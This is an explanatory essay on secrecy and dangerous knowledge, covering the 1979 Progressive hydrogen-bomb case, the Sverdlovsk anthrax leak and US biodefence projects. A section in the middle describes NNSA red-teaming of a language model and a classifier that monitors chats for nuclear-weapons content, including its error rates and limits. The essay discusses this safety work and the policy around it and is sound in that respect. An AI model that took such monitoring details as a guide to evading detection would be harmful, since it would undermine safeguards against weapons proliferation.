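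That was a real secret, but the AEC also withheld the extent of the fallout, which was a different matter. It waited until 15 February 1955 to publish the finding that Bravo had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. For almost a year, people planning how to protect American cities had no official figure for the hazard that would have reached furthest. Scientists at the weapons laboratories had been thinking about contamination for much longer. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, a secret Los Alamos report written by Reines in March 1947, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air. Its cover is now marked "unclassified", next to the dates of two reviews in 2024.

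## The Progressive case of 1979 and the law of nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed secrecy on nuclear weapons as a subject, so it could bind outsiders like the Pennsylvania physicists. Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can use that law to stop a journalist from publishing what he pieced together himself. The government won in March 1979 but dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed much the same information.

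### Restricted Data

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the official definition, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. According to FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in the 1946 Act. It loosened them in 1954 so that industry could build reactors. The 1954 Act also allowed officials to declassify information whose release posed no "undue risk" to the common defence.

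Information that fits the definition is born secret, so no official has to classify it. The Department of Energy decides only what to release. Taken literally, the definition covers even a bomb design that a student works out from library books. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. They report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

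The Act punishes anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or "with reason to believe" that the data will be used that way. Simply having the idea is not an offence. Prosecutors seldom rely on the Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing roughly 150 documents to an Israeli contact. The documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead. Trials over secrets are also awkward for the government, since proving the leak may mean revealing more. But the Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop someone who is about to break it, and the government used that power in 1979.

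### The article and the injunction

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, read publicly available material, and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* gives the article's length as 3,350 words. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

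On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. Two of them concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department asked the magazine to hold the article, then offered to help rewrite the secret parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court intervened. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication.

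Both sides filed sworn statements from experts. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the atmospheric ignition question during the war, supported the government. He said that the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's programmes knew these concepts. The Secretaries of State and Defense warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries. The physicist Theodore Postol, who supported the magazine, relied partly on an article Bethe had published in 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission had made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of that article and print a shorter version.

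The defence argued that any diligent person could find all the information Morland's article contained, and that other nations had it or could get it. The government admitted that some of it was public but said the danger lay in bringing the concepts together for the first time. Warren declined to appoint his own panel of experts because he thought it would only add more opinions. In his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources.

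Warren then had to justify a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren distinguished Morland's article from the Pentagon Papers because the Papers were about past events, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He thought the article was closer to a report of wartime troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government might suppress.

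Warren worried that the article might save a medium-sized country time in developing a hydrogen bomb by helping it avoid dead ends. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb requires a large industrial base and many skilled people. As an example of how long a simple oversight can last, he said that French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to take full account of neutrons multiplying through successive fissions, and that nobody had noticed for about a year.

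Warren rested the decision on what he called a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, though a later court could correct it, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government could result in nuclear annihilation. The argument has obvious force, but he did not estimate how likely the worse outcome was. Without such an estimate, any conceivable path to catastrophe would outweigh any loss of free speech. Warren's language also became stronger. In the body of the opinion, he wrote that the article "could possibly" help a country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, but in the formal findings he wrote that its publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage. "Immediate" is hard to defend, because building a hydrogen bomb takes years.

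Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. That seems right for most debates. But Morland claimed that an outsider could reconstruct the secret, and readers would struggle to judge that claim without seeing the reconstruction.

Before ruling, Warren offered both sides ten days of mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement. The magazine declined the offer, and Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

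### How the secret came out

In May, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found weapons reports containing hydrogen bomb design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake and withdrew them. The magazine argued that there was no longer a secret to protect and asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, his opinion on the request was classified and the defendants could not read it.

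Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre near Chicago, wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to MTSU. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen who had been following the case, gave his own account of the bomb's design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The *Madison Press Connection* published Hansen's letter on 16 September, and other newspapers were threatening to do the same.

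The government abandoned the case the next day. The appeal judges had heard arguments a few days earlier but had not yet ruled, and *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979) records only a dismissal on 1 October. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue.

The government had damaged its own secret. Day had asked officials whether the article was accurate, and by suing they largely confirmed that it was. When they classified the Argonne letter, they showed everyone who had seen it that its list of sources was worth following. Both are clear cases of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Outsiders had been able to reconstruct the design for some time, but few had tried, and the lawsuit gave more people a reason to try.

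Keeping the design secret may still have slowed the spread of the hydrogen bomb. Warren noted that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American one. The cost and difficulty of building the required industry also limited the number, and the case offers no way to separate the two effects. No public evidence appears to connect any country's hydrogen bomb to Morland's article. If the main barrier was industrial, publication did less to help other countries build the bomb than the government feared.

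### The question the courts left open

Warren's ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may forbid people to publish dangerous knowledge that they worked out for themselves. The best argument for such a law is that a weapon design is equally useful to a hostile state whether a spy stole it or a clever reader assembled it. If publishing the design could do enormous and irreversible damage, punishing the author later is no substitute for preventing publication. Congress had also openly named the subject in a statute, which gives a court more to rely on than an official's decision to classify a document. Warren held that the likely harm would have justified his injunction even without the statute.

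However, a person who derives a fact independently has taken nothing from the government and broken no promise to it. She may also be unable to tell that the fact is secret, because the list of what remains secret is itself partly secret. If she asks, as *The Progressive* did, she may end up in court. Morland, quoted by Mark and Scher, later also objected that the Act's wording covers the use of nuclear weapons as well as their manufacture, so discussion of a policy on which national survival depends falls outside ordinary free speech protection.

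The case for restraint is therefore strongest for a small set of design details that would save a weapons programme years of work. It is much weaker for "all data" about the use of nuclear weapons, which is what the Act covers. A court could uphold an order against publishing those details without endorsing the Act's whole definition, but no appeal court has had to make that distinction.

### Testing language models for nuclear knowledge

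Morland gathered and combined scattered public facts, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do the same for anyone who asks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has been testing models for this ability since April 2024, beginning with Anthropic's Claude. For a year, NNSA staff carried out red teaming in a secure environment, trying to draw out dangerous answers.

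The two organisations then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The difficulty was that the NNSA could not show the company its classified knowledge, and the company did not want to show the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that separate talk of building weapons from talk of energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the contents with the company.
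2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the figure as 96%.

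These figures come from an unusual mix of prompts. If the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, and errors made up 3.8% of all labels, then concerning prompts were 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, which would leave roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of labeling all 80 correctly.

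In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people ask about nuclear subjects and ten of them want to build a weapon. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless conversations would produce about 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten of the real cases. When Anthropic applied its classifier to a share of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

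The arrangement is a sensible way to use secret knowledge without handing it over, but neither party can check all of it. Anthropic can't tell whether the list omits a warning sign that was too sensitive to share, and the NNSA can't search real conversations for attempts the classifier missed. Outsiders know even less. They have accuracy figures for the classifier, but Anthropic's announcement gives no results from the year of testing that preceded it, so they can't tell how much the models knew about making weapons.

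### Extending "born secret" to AI and biology

Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model that produces instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it used only public sources. If a company runs the model on its own computers behind a filter, perhaps only the answers would be secret. But if a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, anyone can download them and remove the filters. The weights themselves might then be "born secret" from the moment the information entered them.

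The Act's requirement of "reason to believe" may not protect developers much. Zhang and Henderson read Warren as treating this requirement as met once he found the information harmful. Companies that publish warnings about their models' nuclear risks would find it even harder to plead ignorance. No court has tested these arguments. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to check their models, since private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also doubt that restricting information is the right tool if an ordinary person with a chatbot could reconstruct the secret. Governments might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon.

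Two recent bills would use the Energy Department to test what AI models can do. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a testing programme and hand over code and training data on request. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would set up a programme under the NNSA specifically for nuclear risks. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, introduced it on 27 July 2026. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026), it was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee that week.

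The ATOMIC Act would use the existing category of Restricted Data without widening it. Deseret News (2026) reports that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes "the generation of restricted data", alongside events such as the loss of control of nuclear weapons. A model could therefore cause an incident by answering one question with facts available in a library. A developer without cleared staff might learn that its model had generated restricted data but not which sentence contained it.

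Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026) describes a seven-year programme with yearly reports to Congress, covering only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. When Deseret News asked about dangerous models from smaller companies, Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio answered that many of those models learn from the large ones, so testing the large ones would effectively cover them. This is doubtful, because a developer who copies a model's abilities need not copy its safeguards.

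A more ambitious idea is to classify AI research itself, including work done in universities and companies. Mark and Scher examine this as a way to keep dangerous methods from hostile groups, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. They conclude that no agency now has the authority to do it and that Congress would have to pass a new law. Using that law to block publication would be a prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the same test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm that it faced in 1971 and 1979. In 1979 it could point to a weapon whose effects were known, but Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

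Treating AI methods like nuclear secrets also faces a practical objection. Someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard and can count, while someone with a new method for training AI needs computers, which are far more widely available. Prevention would therefore depend more on secrecy for AI than it does for nuclear weapons, even though researchers in many countries are looking for the same results.

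In the Progressive case, the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while also raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. No American statute makes biological knowledge secret from birth. One modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would need a definition that separated weapons from medicine, which is harder than it was for bombs. Doctors and vaccine makers need to know how a virus spreads between people, but the same finding may help someone make the virus more dangerous. If the definition were as broad as the one for nuclear weapons, a hospital laboratory could create a secret by studying its own patients.

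## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died. Civilian doctors handled the epidemic without knowing its source, and for more than a decade Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of grazing animals. Outside the body the bacterium forms spores that can survive in soil for decades. People catch it through a cut in the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The skin form usually heals, but the other two are usually fatal without treatment. Anthrax does not spread from person to person.

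### Compound 19 and the first deaths

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million inhabitants and was largely closed to foreigners. Its military microbiology centre, Compound 19, stood inside the city and included apartment houses for about 5,000 people. An army base adjoined it, and beyond that was a crowded neighbourhood of small houses. Officials at the centre later said that in 1979 they had been working on an anthrax vaccine. But *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) cites Ken Alibek, a defector and former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons organisation, who said Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such production but permits defensive research.

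The usual explanation for the leak is that maintenance staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the machines then ran for several hours. In *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, Guillemin (2002) treats the missing filter as only one likely theory, since the filtration system may instead have been inadequate.

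From 5 April, veterinary laboratories confirmed anthrax in animals south of the city. On 7 and 8 April hospital doctors became alarmed because apparently healthy people were dying suddenly. They seem not to have heard about the animal cases, and they feared a contagious disease. Some staff refused to come to work, while others stayed at the hospital to avoid infecting their families. On 9 April city officials called Moscow for help. An employee of Compound 19 died that day, two days after falling ill.

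Faina Abramova, the lead pathologist, recognised anthrax during an autopsy on 10 April from bleeding around the brain. A laboratory test confirmed it the next day. At least 21 people were already dead. The military still did not tell the doctors that the spores had come through the air. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military told nobody, including the local health authorities.

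### A well-organised response to the wrong cause

Moscow sent Vladimir Nikiforov, an eminent infectious disease specialist, who told the hospital staff that anthrax was not contagious. Pyotr Burgasov, the Deputy Minister of Health, took charge of the wider response. The city set aside one hospital for screening, intensive care and autopsies. Doctors there treated patients with penicillin and other antibiotics, anti-anthrax serum and artificial respiration.

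According to *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), medical teams visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and sickrooms, and gave the antibiotic tetracycline to everyone in the household. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and workers laid asphalt on unpaved streets. Guards at checkpoints confiscated uninspected meat and burned it. Workers put the dead in coffins with chlorinated lime and buried them in one part of a city cemetery. Police kept families away, and some relatives feared that the authorities had taken the victims for political crimes.

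A vaccination campaign began in mid-April. Meselson and colleagues report that about 80% of 59,000 eligible adults received at least one dose, while Guillemin gives a figure of around 30,000 out of 50,000. She found that reactions to the vaccine and distrust of the government deterred some people. At least two vaccinated people died of anthrax.

A leaflet on anthrax from one district's health service, dated 18 April and printed in 20,000 copies, shows what residents could learn about the disease. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) reproduces it in Russian and English. The leaflet mentions that anthrax can take a pulmonary form, but explains only how people catch it from animals, contaminated soil and food. It tells readers not to buy meat privately, to keep children away from stray dogs and to seek medical help at once if they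 suspect the disease. Someone who had a fever but had eaten no suspect meat could reasonably have concluded that it was not anthrax.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, seized hospital and public health records. Abramova hid her notes and a set of tissue samples.

### Defending the meat account abroad

News of an accident reached the West in January 1980, when a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt described an explosion at a military site and roughly a thousand deaths. In March, the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government replied that people had fallen ill after eating meat from infected livestock. Nikiforov and another Moscow physician gave this account in a Soviet medical journal, but they didn't state the number of cases or mention any deaths. Another Soviet journal reported that two people had been convicted of selling meat from sick animals.

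Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third physician presented the fullest version of the Soviet account in April 1988 to more than 200 scientists and officials in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 cases: 79 of intestinal anthrax, of whom 64 died, and 17 of the skin form, all of whom survived. They traced the outbreak to a single 29-ton lot of bone meal, sold as animal feed by a plant that had failed to sterilise it properly. To explain why almost no children fell ill, they said that families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work and that schools served only inspected meat. They also showed autopsy photographs of bleeding in the intestines.

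Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, had arranged the visit and thought the account was plausible. His reasons were respectable:

- Anthrax was common among animals in the region, which had recorded 35 outbreaks between 1956 and 1968.
- In 1927 infected sausage had apparently killed 27 people in another Soviet city, Yaroslavl.
- Veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people.
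- The epidemic lasted about six weeks, whereas most experts believed that inhaled anthrax killed within days. Families eating stored meat would explain the late cases.

In 1988 he still wanted more evidence, including medical examinations of survivors. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The evidence was too weak to justify that conclusion, because every patient record he had seen came from the government under suspicion.

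### Why classified evidence did not persuade outsiders

American intelligence agencies were right that a weapons accident caused the outbreak. After the first rumours, analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet Defence Minister. A CIA memorandum from around 1980 called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling". Scientists without clearances could not examine it, and Meselson complained in 1988 that both the evidence and the government's evaluation of it were still "largely classified". Outside scientists therefore had only the US government's word for the true explanation, even though the false one came with named doctors, case counts and photographs.

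Classification was only part of the problem. Meselson had seen intelligence reports as a consultant in 1980 and doubted them. The reports relied mostly on second-hand accounts from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been working in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. American agencies also got several details wrong, variously describing an explosion, reporting that the military had barred civilian doctors from treating victims, and repeating estimates of up to 2,000 deaths. Analysts too believed that inhaled anthrax killed quickly, so they proposed that later victims had eaten contaminated meat. Monkey experiments published in the 1950s and 1960s had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks. A wider review of the intelligence might have turned up those experiments, though the outside scientists missed them too.

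The dispute became harder to settle when the Reagan administration linked it to "yellow rain", an allegation that Soviet allies were using toxins in Southeast Asia. Investigations in which Meselson took part helped show that the allegation was unsubstantiated. A scientist who had watched one secret case collapse had some reason to distrust another from the same agencies. That justified withholding judgement about Sverdlovsk, but it was not independent evidence for the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak.

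### How researchers established the cause

Soviet newspapers and magazines began questioning the official account in 1990. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, were debating how to keep concealing the weapons programme, according to internal documents that Hoffman (2010) published. In February 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian President Boris Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a germ warfare installation had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 he said publicly that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause".

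Yeltsin gave no supporting details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt. Stronger evidence came from the samples Abramova had hidden. *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) examined material from 42 autopsies. Co-author Olga Yampolskaya had treated victims in 1979 and had taken part in the Soviet physicians' first talks with Meselson.

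Lymph nodes filter fluid from nearby organs, so damaged nodes can show where an infection entered the body. According to *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993), the nodes in the chest had bled in all 42 cases, but those around the gut had bled in only nine. The intestines had bled in 39 cases, but the pathologists argued that bacteria travelling through the blood from the lungs had caused most or all of this bleeding. The intestinal damage in the 1988 photographs could therefore be genuine without showing that the victims had eaten bad meat.

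Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992, and the team made a second visit in August 1993. Because the KGB had removed most hospital records, the team had to reconstruct the list of cases. It started with 68 names that the Russian government had taken from KGB files to pay compensation, and checked them against graves, surviving hospital lists and the pathologists' notes. Guillemin, the team's anthropologist, directed interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors. The final list contained 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

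The decisive step was mapping where people had been during the day. Home addresses were scattered, with about a third of the dead living outside the main affected district. Soviet physicians had suggested that these people bought meat in the district and carried it home. Meselson and colleagues knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. They mapped day workers at their workplaces, pensioners and night workers at home, and military reservists at the base where they had attended classes. This placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

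Five reservists helped to fix the date because they neither lived nor worked in the area, but had attended daytime classes at the army base next to Compound 19 that began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed wind blowing along the strip from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. that day. Fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of April showed wind from that direction. Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km from Compound 19. The first human and animal cases appeared two to three days after 2 April.

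Some Russian officials objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases nearby. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud spreads sideways as it thins. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, but the total dose across its width fell by only a factor of 4. People farther away were at lower risk, but the cloud reached more of them. Guillemin adds that Compound 19's anthrax workers had been vaccinated.

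### What the DNA studies added

In 1998 Paul Jackson and colleagues reported that tissue from different victims contained several strains of the anthrax bacterium. This conflicted with the Soviet physicians' statement that all their samples appeared to be one strain, and further weakened the bone-meal story. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in the Russian defence ministry, used the same result that year to argue against a leak, asking how one bomb could contain four strains. His objection fails if the source was a laboratory or factory handling several strains. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* (2008) used single-letter differences in DNA to classify the bacteria more precisely.

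*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes a nearly complete genome assembled from two victims. It closely resembled natural Russian strains and a strain used in a Russian vaccine, and showed no sign of genetic engineering or selection for drug resistance. This makes it unlikely that the victims died because scientists had made the bacterium resistant to treatment. The researchers found no mixture of strains in the two samples, though this does not rule out mixtures in other victims. Because the strain is so close to natural ones, its genome alone cannot show whether it came from a laboratory, and the evidence for a leak is still the maps, the wind and the damaged lymph nodes.

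### A leak and a treaty breach are different things

Tracing the spores to Compound 19 did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the 1972 convention, because a defensive programme could also handle anthrax. The amount released therefore mattered.

Meselson and colleagues worked backwards from a factory building about 2.8 km downwind, where roughly 2% of the workers fell ill. They began with an American military estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them. They then used data from monkeys on how deaths rise with dose, which gave a slope of 0.7 for each tenfold increase. The point on a bell curve with 2% of cases below it lies 2.05 standard deviations under the middle, so the dose that kills 2% of people is

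8,000 × 10^(−2.05 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 9 spores

The leak would have had to contain about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams, for the workers to inhale nine each. The assumption that everyone is equally susceptible gave a figure 150 times larger, nearly a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in 1986 that as much as 10 kg escaped, at least 10,000 times either figure. William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons programme, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures.

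The amount of anthrax released matters because a gram could have come from vaccine tests, whereas kilograms would point to weapons production. Nobody measured the release, and estimates of its size depend heavily on how many people a very small dose would kill. Yeltsin and people who had worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme provided better evidence of a breach. Yeltsin told Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

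### What secrecy cost

The military's silence probably caused avoidable deaths, though nobody can say how many. According to the case list of Meselson and colleagues, at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill on 12 April or later, after the laboratory had confirmed anthrax. A warning on 11 April that the anthrax had spread through the air would have reached them before they fell ill. Instead, the authorities gave preventive antibiotics only to patients' households. Many victims had inhaled spores at work, so their colleagues could be in more danger than their families across town.

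A warning might not have saved all 27. The longest incubation in a fatal case was 43 days, so people would have needed antibiotics for weeks, and doctors at the time had little reason to prescribe them for so long. Guillemin counts 17 people who died without any hospital care after the response had begun. She thinks they most likely dismissed their early symptoms, which resemble flu. Some of them might have seen a doctor if they had known they had been in the path of the spores.

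The harm caused by the delay before 11 April is harder to judge. If staff at Compound 19 understood on 2 April what had happened, they could have warned the city before anyone fell ill. But Guillemin thinks the military may not have realised at first that spores had escaped. In that case, the earliest realistic warning would have come around 6 or 7 April, when there were confirmed animal cases and a Compound 19 employee fell ill. No public record shows when the military knew.

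Secrecy did not cause every harm, since carelessness with a filter can happen in an open laboratory too. Soviet laboratory testing was adequate, confirmation took about a day, and the hospital treatment seems to have been competent. The false explanation also came with some useful advice, to seek help for suspected anthrax. Washing buildings probably made little difference either way, because settled spores seldom become airborne again in large numbers.

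Rumours of hundreds or thousands of hidden deaths have little support. Russia offered pensions to victims' families in 1992, and by the following year only four new families had come forward. Abramova's notes and the cemetery do not suggest a much larger death toll either. The number of survivors is less certain, because the Soviet physicians had reported 32 but the team could confirm only 11.

Guillemin compares Sverdlovsk with a 1972 smallpox epidemic in Yugoslavia that had no military origin. Iraq had not reported an outbreak in Baghdad, where a Yugoslav pilgrim caught the disease in early February. Doctors in Yugoslavia did not recognise it until 14 March. The disease infected 175 people there and killed 35. Yugoslav doctors, like those in Sverdlovsk, organised a vigorous response once they had a diagnosis, but Iraq's silence had helped to delay that diagnosis.

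Secrecy about the Sverdlovsk leak also protected the weapons programme. Yeltsin said that he raised the matter in 1979 with Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered the production facilities scrapped. According to Yeltsin, the laboratories moved to another region instead. The Soviet Union built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American officials did not learn the plant's full extent until they visited in 1995.

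## Secret American biodefence projects, 1997 to 2001

In September 2001 the United States had to claim that three of its classified biological projects were defensive. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both said the same of their programmes while building germ arsenals. Other governments found such claims hard to refute, because the treaty banning biological weapons permits defensive work and provides no inspectors. No public evidence suggests that the United States meant to use germs as weapons, but some American officials still thought that one of the projects broke the treaty.

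### What the Biological Weapons Convention permits

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) describes it as the first treaty to ban the development, production and stockpiling of an entire class of weapons. Its central rule, Article I, has two paragraphs with different wording.

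The first paragraph bars states from making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". A laboratory may therefore hold a small sample to test a vaccine, but a ton of the same germ would be hard to justify. The second paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war, with no exception for protective work.

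Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* traces the American position to a 1969 White House memorandum that allowed research into the offensive side of germ warfare where defence required it. But in 1989 the commander of the Army's main infectious disease laboratory gave a stricter reading, telling a Senate committee that the convention prohibited research to make microbes more dangerous or easier to spread.

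The convention has no formal system for checking compliance, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. In 1986 members agreed to exchange information each year, and in 1991 they expanded the list of what to declare, which includes biodefence programmes. Few members submit these declarations, and Enemark describes their quality as poor. The American declarations mentioned none of the three projects until journalists had revealed them.

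Inspectors would not settle every case. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory both grow germs in bulk, and a scientist testing a defence has to understand the attack. Defensive and offensive work differ mostly in what people plan to do with the results. Foreign governments can rarely observe those plans, so they tend to judge a programme by what it could do.

### The three projects

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed the projects in The New York Times on 4 September 2001. Nearly everything publicly known about the projects comes from these reporters and the official statements that followed.

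The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran a project called Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed bomb for spreading germs. After failing to obtain one, the agency built a copy that lacked a fuse and other parts, and tested it with harmless substitutes to learn how much damage the real weapon might do. The CIA's lawyers approved the project because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of it only after it had begun, and some of President Bill Clinton's aides doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found no violation. Officials debated the question again after the tests but could not agree.

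The second project, which Enemark calls Bacchus, belonged to the Pentagon. In 1999 and 2000 its experts assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to find out whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same unnoticed. This factory also handled only harmless substitutes. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, attributed the site to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which counters weapons of mass destruction. Former Clinton officials told the reporters that the Pentagon never reported the project to the White House.

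Jefferson was a wider Pentagon programme, begun in 1997, to avoid being surprised by foreign germ and chemical weapons. The controversial part was a Defense Intelligence Agency plan from early 2001 to reproduce a modified microbe that Russian scientists had described in a journal, and check whether the vaccine given to American soldiers still worked against it. The CIA had considered the same experiment but hesitated because it had no specific report of anyone turning the microbe into a weapon. Pentagon lawyers said the plan complied with the treaty, and the reporters expected the National Security Council to give final approval that month. Clarke said on 4 September that nobody had yet made the microbe in the United States.

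American officials had also been openly asking Russia for a sample since 1997. In August 2001 a Russian laboratory applied for permission to export one, and the application was still pending when the story broke.

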